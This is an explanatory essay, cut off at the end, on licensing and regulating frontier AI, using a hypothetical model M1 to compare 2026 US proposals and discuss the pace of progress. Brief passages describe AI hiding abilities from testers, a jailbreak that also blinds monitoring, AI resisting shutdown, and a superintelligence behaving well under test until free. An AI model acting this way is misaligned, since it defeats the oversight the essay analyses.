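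A company traditionally needs two permissions from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC): a permit to build a reactor and a licence to run it. It submits a safety analysis that describes the site and the design, lists the accidents the plant must survive and shows how it would survive them. NRC staff check the calculations, a committee of outside experts advises them, and local residents can ask for a hearing. Since 1989 companies have been able to apply instead for a single combined licence. Those that do must pass a list of inspections and tests before loading fuel.

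Nuclear licensing can be very slow. The owners of the Vogtle plant in Georgia applied in 2008 to build two reactors and got their licence in 2012. The first reactor entered commercial service in 2023, with construction taking up most of the time since the application. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months.

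NRC inspectors work full-time at each plant, and the commission can shut one down. It did so at Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania in 1987 after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty.

The worst accident at a US commercial reactor, the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, gave the two million people living nearby an average radiation dose smaller than that from a chest X-ray. But the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) authorised no new power reactors between 1978 and 2012. Weak demand for electricity, high interest rates and rising construction costs were partly responsible, so licensing explains at most part of the gap. Where utilities burned coal instead, the air pollution killed people, and the NRC's safety record does not include those deaths.

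Meltdowns are too rare for engineers to measure their frequency by counting, so they calculate it from the failure rates of parts. If a pump and its backup each fail one time in 100 when needed, and the failures are independent, both should fail together one time in 10,000. But a single event can disable several parts, as in 2011, when a tsunami flooded most of the emergency generators at the Fukushima plant in Japan.

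### What carries over to AI

Approval is easiest when a product has a defined use. The FDA approves a drug for a disease, but people can use a general model such as M1 for almost anything. The AI Now Institute therefore thinks FDA-style approval suits a particular application, such as a system that reads hospital scans, better than the general model behind it. Salvador would have regulators approve the model itself but concentrate on dangers to large numbers of people. An official can test whether M1 helps people make biological weapons without knowing everything else it might do, but a hospital would learn very little from that approval about whether M1 reads scans correctly.

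Regulators also need to know how a product might fail. *An FDA for AI?* (2024), by Carpenter and Carson Ezell, argues that a simple form of approval regulation fits frontier AI badly. The harms may be too uncertain to assign probabilities to, and they can spread from one system to another. The product is also hard to define, and many organisations share responsibility for it. Carpenter and Ezell do not rule out approval, and they think governments could prepare for it by learning from other kinds of AI regulation and improving the tests.

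Drug companies can agree with the FDA on end points because doctors broadly know what recovery looks like. Nobody has a similar understanding of what a safe general-purpose model looks like. Salvador considers this one of the most troubling obstacles, since an official would need a complete list of requirements and a reliable test for each.

Unlike a drug, M1 would keep changing after approval. The FAA has a procedure for approving changes to aircraft designs, but it used that procedure to approve the Boeing 737 MAX, which later had two fatal crashes. The Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General found that the FAA's guidance did not adequately address new technology in old aircraft. The office's recommendation to update the rule remains open.

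Finally, most of the harm from a drug or an aircraft comes after the company sells it, though trial patients and test pilots take risks earlier. An AI model can do harm before release, as the Hugging Face break-in showed. The NRC's two permissions fit AI more closely because the first is required before anything dangerous is on the site.

Salvador's scheme, which borrows mainly from the FAA, would cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, such as M1. Before training, M1's developer, Marlpit, would have to describe the model's design, predict its abilities at several points during training and show that its data centre was secure. If M1 became more capable than predicted, the regulator could pause the training. The regulator would also draw up the requirements M1 had to meet, called a certification basis, and Marlpit would plan an experiment to test each one. If M1 passed, Marlpit could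 release it under ongoing conditions. Salvador admits that a company might fake its results, secretly use a model before approval or release a different model from the one it had tested.

The speed of approval would also be a problem. Salvador estimated in 2024 that leading developers released a new generation of models every one to two years. If approving M1 took as long as approving a changed aircraft, its successors would be ready before it was approved. Even a drug-style review of six to ten months would take up a large part of M1's time at the frontier.

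### A safety case for M1

A safety case could make up for the lack of standard tests. Marlpit would write a structured argument that M1 is safe enough for a stated use, support each step with evidence, and submit the argument for the official to challenge. British regulators have long relied on safety cases, and extended them to offshore oil platforms after an explosion and fire on Piper Alpha killed 167 people in 1988.

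Suppose Marlpit wants to offer M1 as an online service for a year. Its main claim might be that M1 will enable no more than two serious attacks on hospitals in that time. The simplest argument for this claim would be that M1 cannot carry out such an attack. Marlpit would have to show that skilled testers had tried hard to make M1 do it, and that M1 had not hidden its abilities. This argument fails if the official's team has already found that M1 can break into hospital networks.

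Marlpit could argue instead that its safeguards will stop attackers. Suppose it expects 1,000 serious attempts a year. Identity checks stop 90 per cent of them, M1 refuses 90 per cent of the rest, and monitoring catches 90 per cent of those that remain. The expected number of successful attacks is

1,000 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1

which is within the limit. As with a reactor's pumps, the calculation assumes that the safeguards fail independently. If any trick that gets past M1's refusals also hides the conversation from the monitoring system, the last safeguard adds nothing and the expected number rises to 10. The official would therefore ask for tests of the safeguards together, and for evidence that 1,000 attempts is a realistic figure.

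The safety case would also list events that would invalidate it, such as the discovery of a new way around M1's refusals, an update that makes M1 more capable or a plan to publish its weights. If any of these occurred, Marlpit would have to revise the argument or withdraw M1. Mark and Scher want developers to make a safety case for release before development begins, when the case would have to rest on forecasts.

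The quality of a safety case depends on the people who write and check it. In 2006 a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Its safety case was about a year old. The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the safety case had left about 40 per cent of the hazards open, and that many of the people involved had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had been flying for 30 years.

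## Competing proposals on who may block a model

Suppose the official's tests show that M1 can break into hospital networks, and Marlpit still plans to release it on time. No American statute written for frontier AI lets her stop the release. Companies, campaigners and members of Congress proposed changes to the law in 2026, and most of them want better testing. They disagree about who, if anyone, should be able to act on a bad result, when, and on what grounds.

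### The state laws

The laws in California, New York and Illinois leave the decision to block a model to the developer. According to CSIS, none of the newer bills in those three states or Michigan revives the shutdown requirement in S.B. 1047, which California's governor vetoed in 2024.

Legislators in California and New York also dropped requirements for outside evaluation. California legislators added a duty to hire a third-party evaluator to S.B. 53 in July 2025, then removed it from the final text. New York legislators cut a similar duty from the RAISE Act after fierce opposition. Illinois kept its requirement, but an auditor there who finds fault with Marlpit's safety practices cannot block M1.

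### OpenAI's blueprint

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, published on 2 June 2026, proposes a federal law that would require the most capable models to undergo a CAISI evaluation before public release, once CAISI has the necessary staff and equipment. CAISI would examine a model's abilities and safeguards and recommend changes, but it would have no power to "approve or block deployments". The developer would have to publish the findings and its response to them. If CAISI missed its deadline, even for lack of staff or computers, the developer could release the model without penalty.

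The best argument for this plan is that CAISI can't yet judge models, so giving it a veto would produce arbitrary refusals and long delays. Publication would still pressure Marlpit, because hospitals and insurers would know about M1's abilities and a court might later ask why Marlpit ignored the warning. OpenAI also wants federal agencies to stop using unevaluated frontier models on government systems. A company whose evaluation ran late could release its model but not sell it to the government.

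Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology, points out that the strength of this check depends on CAISI's capacity. If Congress passed the law but gave CAISI too little money, developers would only have to wait for the deadline to pass. Khan also notes that there is no agreed way to measure two of the dangers OpenAI lists, loss of control and AI that speeds up its own development. OpenAI proposes that CAISI work out the methods with help from the developers.

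The blueprint opens with the principle that democratic governments, not companies acting alone, must set the safeguards for AI. But once CAISI published its warning about the hospitals, Marlpit alone would decide whether to release M1.

### Anthropic's and Google's proposals

Eight days after OpenAI, Anthropic published its own framework, along with an essay by Dario Amodei called *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He argued that disclosure laws were no longer enough. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* reported that he wanted mandatory tests for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and the automation of AI research. Under his proposal, the government could block a model that did not meet "high standards of safety", or reverse its release. Amodei compared this to the rules for cars, aircraft and drugs.

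Under this plan, the official could hold M1 back because of what it might do to hospitals, and the same rule would bind Marlpit's rivals. The power to reverse a release also matters because people often discover a model's abilities only after it is in wide use. That power would do little about an open-weight model, however.

The main difficulty is setting the standard. The official can test M1's hacking skills on a copy of a hospital network, but she has no comparable test for whether M1 will make AI research dangerously fast. Khan raises this problem with OpenAI's plan, but it is more serious for Anthropic's, because a misleading test could keep a harmless model off the market or give a dangerous one the government's approval.

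Google has also published a blueprint for federal legislation. In *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, complained that no law or proposal, including those from all three companies, required a developer's safety practices to be adequate to the risks. This seems harsh on Anthropic, which asked for high standards and a way to enforce them. The complaint applies more clearly to OpenAI's plan, which would let Marlpit publish a bad result and carry on.

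### ARI's framework

In August ARI published its own plan, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*. It would cover companies that had spent at least $100 million on training in the past year and had trained, or started to train, a model with at least 10²⁶ FLOP. A federal regulator would set minimum standards for their safety frameworks, and government examiners would check both the frameworks and the models. Each framework would have to state the conditions under which the company would stop developing or releasing a model.

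If the regulator and Marlpit disagreed about whether a safeguard was good enough, Marlpit would have to stop until they settled the dispute. This rule resembles a licence, since uncertainty would hold Marlpit back. OpenAI's plan instead lets the company go ahead if the evaluation is unfinished.

ARI would add an emergency power for dangers that the standards had missed. Certain senior officials could halt a model's training, internal use or release, or recall it. Their order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. The order would then stay in force while the court considered the case, but only for a fixed period. The court could uphold the order only if there was substantial evidence of severe harm that was present or imminent.

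This combination lets officials act quickly and makes them justify themselves soon afterwards. The plan handles ordinary disputes less well, because ARI sets no time limit for them. An examiner who wanted to delay M1 could keep objecting to its safeguards without using the emergency power. ARI would have the law expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it, which would at least force a review.

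### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July. They wrote it by revising their 269-page discussion draft from June, the Great American AI Act, over seven weeks of consultation, according to Capitol Releases.

The bill would license only auditors. A large developer would have to file a statement about its ownership and contacts before working on a frontier model, which is a form of registration. The very largest developers would also have to hire a licensed auditor to assess, at least every six months, how they handle catastrophic risk. An auditor who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to tell the Secretary of Commerce.

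The Secretary could then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use. The U.S. Congress text defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. The harm must come from a single incident of certain kinds, such as a cyberattack carried out without meaningful human oversight. The risk must also be present or impending to justify an order.

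Suppose the Secretary serves a provisional order against M1 on 1 March. Marlpit has ten days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary must decide the case within 30 days of the request. The order lapses by 15 April unless the Secretary replaces it with a final order. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it repeatedly by making a new finding each time. Until there is a final order, courts can review the provisional order only on constitutional grounds, so Marlpit might wait six weeks for a judge. Under ARI's plan, the government would have to go to court within three days.

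Defying an order could cost up to $10 million a day, and a person who did so wilfully could face up to ten years in prison. The order would also cover modified versions of M1 and any later model trained largely on its outputs. It would not bind anyone acting independently who had already downloaded M1's weights.

Supporters can argue that the bill reserves the most drastic power for the worst cases and makes the government give reasons. But its high threshold could exclude serious dangers. If criminals used M1 in 20 separate attacks on hospitals that each killed five patients, 100 people would die without any one incident exceeding the threshold of 50 deaths. The Secretary could act only if a single attack did enough financial damage or a bigger attack looked likely.

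*FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026) gives ARI's assessment of the bill, which differs from ARI's own plan partly in how it treats auditors. The bill would protect them from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe, with an exception for wilful misconduct that causes death or serious injury. ARI thinks auditors should have no such protection when public safety depends on their work, because it would leave careless auditors with little to lose.

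### The Hawley–Blumenthal bill and the AI Kill Switch Act

Senators Hawley and Blumenthal have moved some way from the licensing framework they announced in 2023. Their current Senate bill, S. 2938, would require developers of advanced AI to take part in an evaluation programme run by the Department of Energy. Companies that did not take part would be barred from releasing their models and fined at least $1 million a day. The bill would therefore block M1 if Marlpit refused to take part, but if Marlpit took part and M1 did badly, the participation requirement alone would not keep M1 off the market.

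The case for starting this way is that Congress would get evidence before deciding what to forbid. In September the senators wrote to congressional leaders that "industry-led evaluations are not enough", as Solender reported. But a programme that gathers evidence while releases continue might reveal a serious danger too late to prevent the harm.

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act days after OpenAI announced the break-in at Hugging Face, as Rozen (2026) reported in *AI ‘kill switch’ bill floated by US House lawmakers*. The bill would require companies that meet its cost and revenue tests to be able to cut off users and shut down their systems. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order them to do so after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence.

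In a press release announcing the bill (2026), Lieu's office described this as a power over systems that "can cause catastrophic harm". The bill's text is narrower, because the Secretary must first determine that a "covered incident" has occurred outside structured testing. Test results showing that M1 could attack hospitals would not be enough.

Covered incidents include unintended behaviour that kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million in economic damage. They also include cases where an AI system resists a shutdown or hides abilities from a monitoring system. The broadest category is a "loss-of-control scenario", in which an AI system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. Its literal wording might cover fairly minor faults, although the Secretary's response would have to be proportionate.

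Marlpit would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider an order and would have to obey it in the meantime. The request would fail if the Secretary did not answer within five days. Marlpit could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days of the order. Defying the order could cost up to $20 million a day, compared with $2 million for other violations. Unlike the FRONTIER Act, the U.S. Congress text sets no expiration date for an order.

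A shutdown power makes sense for a model that is already causing trouble, since it is better to know before an emergency whether the company can turn the model off. But the power offers little protection against a catastrophe that is over within hours.

### How the proposals compare

| Proposal | Who can stop a model | At what point | On what grounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| State laws | The developer | Any | Its own judgement |
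| OpenAI's blueprint | The developer | Any | Its own judgement, after a published evaluation |
| Anthropic's framework | The government | Before or after release | The model does not meet safety standards |
| ARI's framework | The regulator, or senior officials and then a court in an emergency | Training, internal use, release or afterwards | A safeguard is inadequate or in dispute, or severe harm is imminent |
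| FRONTIER Act | The Secretary of Commerce | Training, internal use, release or afterwards | Imminent catastrophic risk |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | The federal government | Before release | The developer has not taken part in evaluation |
| AI Kill Switch Act | The Secretary of Homeland Security | After an incident | A covered incident has occurred |

Most of these plans would let Marlpit release M1 if the responsible office never decided, so they are not licensing schemes. Anthropic's comes closest, because an aircraft manufacturer has to wait for approval. ARI's plan could have a similar effect once a dispute had begun.

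As of early December 2026, Congress has passed none of the bills. The Democrats won control of the House in the November elections and will take over in January. Lieu, whom House Democrats elected as their caucus chair on 18 November, wants Congress to pass the AI Kill Switch Act before then. The FRONTIER Act is still in committee. Trahan published a summary of a revised version on 19 November, but Broadband Breakfast reported at the end of the month that the text was still unpublished. Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends in early January will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

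### Whether federal law should override state laws

A federal law can pre-empt, or override, state laws. The June draft of the Great American AI Act would have pre-empted for three years state laws on how companies build AI systems, while letting states regulate how people use them, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). The replacement federal rules borrowed heavily from California's and New York's, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

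Supporters of pre-emption think the whole country should have the same AI rules. The White House calls AI development "an inherently interstate phenomenon" that affects foreign policy and national security, according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*. Marlpit can't easily train a different M1 for each state. If California adopted the strictest rules, Marlpit would probably follow them everywhere, and people in Texas would be governed by rules from legislators they didn't elect.

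Opponents reply that the states acted while Congress did not. Brad Carson, ARI's president, told Roll Call (2026) that the June draft would turn the present floor for state laws into "a federal ceiling". States could then do nothing about new dangers until Congress acted again. Khan adds that pre-emption can take effect on the day a law passes, but CAISI might need years to develop its tests. Until then, neither level of government would have working rules.

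The July version of the FRONTIER Act is narrower than the June draft. It would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in three areas: disclosure of catastrophic risks, outside auditing and incident reporting. States could still protect children, regulate the use of AI and set rules for their own purchases. It is unclear whether the word "new" would spare state laws already in force.

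The bill would also appear to bar states from requiring developers to get approval for a model on the grounds of catastrophic risk. It creates no federal approval requirement either, so Marlpit would not need such approval from anyone in the United States.

Under Trahan's November summary, by contrast, federal law would override weaker state laws and keep more protective ones. Lieu also wants a federal minimum that states can exceed. ARI proposes that complying with a federal rule should count as complying with a state rule when the federal one covers the same conduct and protects people at least as well. This would spare Marlpit some duplicate paperwork without removing any protection, but it would not give Marlpit the single set of national rules that OpenAI wants in return for accepting mandatory evaluation.

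### Do the leading companies want to shut out rivals?

When a company asks for regulation, people reasonably suspect that it expects the rules to hurt its competitors more. Suppose the tests and audits for a frontier model cost $20 million a year. That would add 0.2 per cent to the costs of a company that spends $10 billion a year on AI, but 10 per cent to those of a challenger that spends $200 million.

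OpenAI says its plan would spare start-ups by covering only the most capable systems. Khan finds no provision for this protection in the blueprint. A start-up would meet the full cost just as it tried to catch up with the leaders, and OpenAI doesn't specify the threshold or who would pay. The leading companies would also help to design the tests, and might favour methods that suit their own models. A rule against publishing the weights of powerful models would help them even more, because free open-weight models compete with the products they sell.

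But some of the evidence doesn't fit the suspicion. OpenAI and Anthropic disagree on the most important point, whether the government should have a veto. Anthropic's proposal would affect frontier companies first, including Anthropic, because they introduce new abilities. The FRONTIER Act would apply its six-monthly assessments only to the very largest developers, so a small challenger would avoid them.

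The charge is therefore a good reason to examine the thresholds, the fees and who writes the tests, though the companies' motives don't affect whether M1 can break into a hospital. A legislature could keep the power to block models and still set fees in proportion to revenue, pay for a new entrant's first evaluation, and forbid developers to write the standards that bind them.

### A state-run project

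Some people think the government should build the most advanced AI itself. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to develop artificial general intelligence, meaning AI at least as good as people at every kind of thinking. The commission envisaged long-term contracts with private companies and wanted the United States to succeed before China. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill is more cautious about state control, and would have the Department of Energy draw up options for managing superintelligence, including nationalisation.

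The best case for a state project assumes that it would replace private development at the frontier. With only one developer in the country, no company would have to rush M1 out to beat a rival's similar model. The government could guard the weights as it guards nuclear secrets, and it could pause development for a year without going bankrupt. Voters could also remove the politicians in charge.

The main objection to the project is that it would concentrate too much power. Whoever controlled it could use it for surveillance, propaganda or war, and no independent regulator could stop them. The government would have to both promote and police the project, as the Atomic Energy Commission did with nuclear power. Secrecy would make this conflict of interest worse, because the public might never hear about an accident like the one at Hugging Face.

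A national project could also provoke other countries and replace a race between companies with one between governments, which would not obviously be safer. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that rivals would see a Manhattan Project for AI as a bid for dominance and might sabotage it.

### A ban on superintelligence

Senator Bernie Sanders's bill would ban superintelligence, which usually means AI that far surpasses people at almost every intellectual task. Some campaigners want governments to ban it by treaty. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published a statement calling for a ban until there was broad scientific consensus that superintelligence could be developed safely and strong public support for developing it. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped make modern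 AI possible.

Supporters of a ban have a serious argument against every other proposal in the table. A veto is useful only if the official can tell when to use it. A superintelligent system might recognise the official's tests and behave well until it was free, and nobody knows how to rule that out. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that building such a system with anything like present methods would kill everyone. If they are right, it is dangerous to let any official grant permission, because companies and politicians will press for it. Under a ban, no official could be bribed or persuaded to grant permission, because none would have the power to do so.

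The main objection is that nobody can recognise superintelligence before it exists, so a ban has to forbid something easier to measure. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Soares and Yudkowsky work, drafted a treaty in 2025 that would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. M1 took 120 times that much computation. M2, the smaller model that falls just short of the EU's threshold, took nine times as much, although nobody would call it superintelligent. The treaty would stop companies from training successors to many models people already use, and society would lose any medicines or other benefits those successors might have produced.

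Campaigners can reply that the limit has to be low because training methods keep improving, and because a model short of superintelligence might help its developer build a superintelligent one. How much a society should give up for that safety margin depends on how likely the disaster is, and informed people's estimates range from negligible to near certain.

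## Why law lags technology, and what shortens the lag

Technology tends to change faster than the law that governs it, which lawyers call the pacing problem. *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law* (Marchant, 2011) argues that new technologies are developing ever faster while legislatures, regulators and courts have, if anything, slowed down. As a result, some problems fall under outdated rules and others have no meaningful oversight.

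### Too early to know, too late to change

The British scholar David Collingridge described a dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, a government can easily change how it develops, but nobody knows what harm it will do. By the time the harm is obvious, people have built businesses and habits around the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge's example was an early British royal commission that thought the motor car's most serious problem was dust from untarred roads. Working faster would not have helped the commission foresee the more serious harms.

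The official can intervene in M1 most easily before training, but at that point has only Marlpit's forecasts to go on. Cars took decades to become hard to control, but M1 would become hard to control on the day Marlpit published its weights. Collingridge advised governments to prefer decisions they could easily reverse later. On that advice, the official should worry more about a release of weights than about an online service that Marlpit can switch off.

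### Rules that age and rules that don't

The Australian law professor Lyria Bennett Moses thinks the image of law losing a race with technology is too simple. In *Recurring Dilemmas* (2007) she distinguishes four problems a new technology may cause: it may call for a new rule, leave people unsure how an old rule applies, make an old rule cover too much or too little, or make an old rule pointless. Much existing law has none of these problems. For example, someone who uses M1 to break into a hospital's computers commits the same crime as someone who types the commands by hand.

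Rules age quickly when they name a technique instead of the outcome legislators care about. A 1986 US law let investigators obtain emails more than 180 days old without a warrant, when few providers kept messages that long. Providers later began storing mail for years, so the rule exposed much of people's private correspondence. A compute threshold has the same weakness because it is a proxy for danger, and the relation between compute and danger keeps changing.

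A rule against recklessly releasing a dangerous model would go out of date much more slowly. But Marlpit could not be sure what counted as reckless until a court ruled on it, probably after an attack. The licensing official has to decide before there are any outcomes to judge, so she needs something she can measure in advance, and those measures go out of date.

### Where the time goes

Suppose an AI model has a dangerous ability that no existing law covers. Someone first has to notice it. OpenAI's engineers saw some unauthorised traffic from their agents about two months before they understood it, and an outside official might have taken longer. Legislators then have to decide to act, someone has to draft rules that companies can follow, and the government has to hire people to apply them. Companies usually get time to comply before enforcement begins.

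The EU's AI Act has taken years to go through these steps. The European Commission published a discussion paper in February 2020 and proposed the law in April 2021, with no specific rules for general-purpose models. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, during the negotiations, and legislators added rules for these models before they reached a deal in December 2023. The law came into force in August 2024. Duties for developers of general-purpose models began in August 2025, and the Commission could fine them from August 2026.

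The EU's rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring, were due to apply in August 2026, but the EU postponed them to December 2027, largely because the technical standards that companies needed were late. Rules for high-risk AI in products that already have their own safety laws will follow in August 2028. Some of the earlier delay in passing the law was useful, because the 2021 proposal barely addressed the models that now cause the most concern.

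In the United States, after a law passes, an agency often has to write rules to carry it out. The agency normally has to publish a draft, invite comments and respond to the important ones, and the White House reviews significant rules before they become final. In 2009 the Government Accountability Office found that 16 rules it studied had taken about four years on average, ranging from one year to nearly 14. In 2012 it found that workplace safety standards had taken more than seven years on average. The first sample is small, and workplace standards face unusually demanding legal tests, so an AI agency might be quicker, though a new one would have to hire its staff first.

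In September 2026, three days after Amodei asked AI companies to slow down, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) found that no AI bill had enough support to advance. Stanciuc quoted the Democratic senator Mark Warner's general explanation for why Congress is slow to act: "We never do anything until we have a holy heck moment." Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said the companies could regulate themselves and that the United States would lose its lead over China under a moratorium. President Trump called the issue a "hoax". The Senate majority leader, John Thune, was working on a bill with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar but didn't know whether it would win support. His deputy, John Barrasso, saw nothing ready for a vote.

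In June a supporter of federal legislation told Semafor that a framework could pass if Trump endorsed it and overcame critics such as his former adviser Steve Bannon, who wanted stricter rules. By September Trump opposed any new restrictions. Faster drafting would have made little difference, because the main disagreement was about whether Congress should act at all.

### How far AI moves in the meantime

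METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures progress by the length of the tasks that models can complete. It times skilled professionals on software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks, gives the same tasks to AI models, and fits a curve for each model that relates its chance of success to the time a person needs. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the "50 per cent time horizon" as the task length at which that chance is one half. A model with a two-hour horizon has about an even chance of completing a task that takes a person two hours, though the model usually finishes several times faster.

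METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) estimates that the longest horizon doubled about every 196 days between 2019 and 2025. The doubling time falls to 131 days for models released since 2023 and to 89 days for those released since 2024. The number of doublings during a legal delay is

doublings = length of the delay ÷ doubling time

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began 1,564 days after the Commission proposed the law. At 196 days per doubling, that is about eight doublings. The table gives the number of doublings for other delays.

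| Delay | Years | Doublings at 196 days | At 131 days | At 89 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, from proposal to entry into force | 3.3 | 6 | 9 | 13 |
| To duties for general-purpose models | 4.3 | 8 | 12 | 18 |
| To fines for developers of those models | 5.3 | 10 | 15 | 22 |
| To rules for high-risk uses | 6.6 | 12 | 18 | 27 |
| To rules for high-risk AI in regulated products | 7.3 | 14 | 20 | 30 |
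| Average US rule in the GAO's 2009 study | 4 | 7 | 11 | 16 |
| Average US workplace safety standard | 7 | 13 | 20 | 29 |

Eight doublings multiply the horizon by 256, and 18 multiply it by about 260,000. The right-hand column is not a forecast, because a rate that METR observed over two years may not last for seven. Comparing two actual models is safer. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, while the EU was negotiating, and GPT-5 a few days after the duties for general-purpose models began. METR estimates their horizons at 3.5 and 214 minutes, a 61-fold increase, or almost six doublings, in less than two and a half years.

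Horizons are a rough guide to what AI can do at work. METR uses self-contained tasks with clear success criteria, while most jobs are messier. It also regards measurements above 16 hours as unreliable with its current tasks. Some doublings are harder than others. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's data and found that going from three minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

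The doubling time seems more reliable than the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyses the trend, allowing for uncertainty in how long people take to complete the tasks, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation. A systematic error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

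Naam (2026) raises a more serious objection in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, comparing extrapolations of METR's trend with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80 per cent success rate, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's real one and 41 times Google's. OpenAI's real horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolated. But even if the horizon for real work doubled only every 392 days, half as fast as METR's long-run trend, it would have doubled four times between the AI Act's proposal and its first duties for general-purpose models.

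The table matters most for rules that depend on a particular level of ability or test. A well-written rule can still work after many doublings, and a longer horizon does not by itself make a model more dangerous.

### Why legislators can't just plan ahead

Recent forecasts suggest that legislators who wrote a law for the AI models they expected to exist when it took effect would badly misjudge those models. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, checked 18 months of predictions and found that superforecasters, the general public and AI experts had all underestimated progress, while the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. In August 2025, Todd had estimated that AI would score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026. It scored 94 per cent by September.

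Specialists did worse on some questions. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate was that AI would solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems, some of the most famous in mathematics, in about 2054. According to Todd, AI appears to have solved one in September 2026. Todd was right, though, that AI would not yet have large effects on economic output or employment, so change there was slower than progress on tests.

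Todd explains that in early 2025 it was unclear whether a recent acceleration would continue. He often assumed a rate midway between the old trend and the new one, but the new trend continued. A legislator looking at METR's three doubling times faces the same uncertainty. Over a four-year rulemaking, the time horizon would grow about 175-fold at the slowest rate and nearly 90,000-fold at the fastest.

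Even people who measure AI for a living have trouble keeping up with it. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the longest time horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. Less than two months later, Cotra (2026) called that forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, because METR had already estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. The estimate's 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because few of METR's tasks were still hard enough to test the model. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure.

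AI progress may also be speeding up. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's study of how much AI was accelerating research at Anthropic. METR estimated that capabilities had advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding 19 months, with a plausible range of 1.3 to three times, and that AI's contribution to the research probably explained most of the change. Outsiders can't fully check this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses.

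OpenAI's data can also be read in more than one way. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) examines how well the company's models predict unseen text before the later stages of training. The models' error, on a logarithmic scale, fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, or seven times as fast. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), by a commenter on the forum LessWrong, suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up this kind of training for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, much of the jump was catching up and improvement should slow, but if AI is now speeding up its own development, improvement could get faster still.

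### Faster kinds of rule

A legislature can pass one law that lets others act quickly later, usually by setting a goal and leaving the details to an agency. Congress could forbid the release of models that pose an unreasonable risk, for example, and have an agency decide which tests M1 must pass. Congress then wouldn't have to vote on every new test, but voters can't remove the agency's staff, and the GAO's figures show that agencies can be slow too. A vague law is also more likely to be challenged in court, especially since 2024, when the US Supreme Court ended courts' practice of deferring to an agency's reasonable interpretation of an unclear statute.

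#### Adjustable thresholds

Legislators can delegate a narrower power, such as changing a number. The European Commission can change the AI Act's compute threshold, subject to objections from the European Parliament and national governments, but by April 2026 it had not committed to doing so. Companies also need some warning of changes. If officials lowered a threshold two months into M1's four-month training run, Marlpit might have to stop a project that was lawful when it began.

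Officials may need to change what a threshold measures as well as where it is set. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that AI companies set themselves limits based partly on pretraining loss, the error that Cotra and Denain examined. Each company would promise not to cross a limit until it was better at understanding and monitoring its models. Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), welcomed the idea on the company's behalf in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, but saw drawbacks in using loss as a limit. Pretraining loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later training that teaches models to write code and solve scientific problems. If a law relied on loss alone, Marlpit could make M1 much more capable through later training without crossing the limit.

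#### Expiry dates

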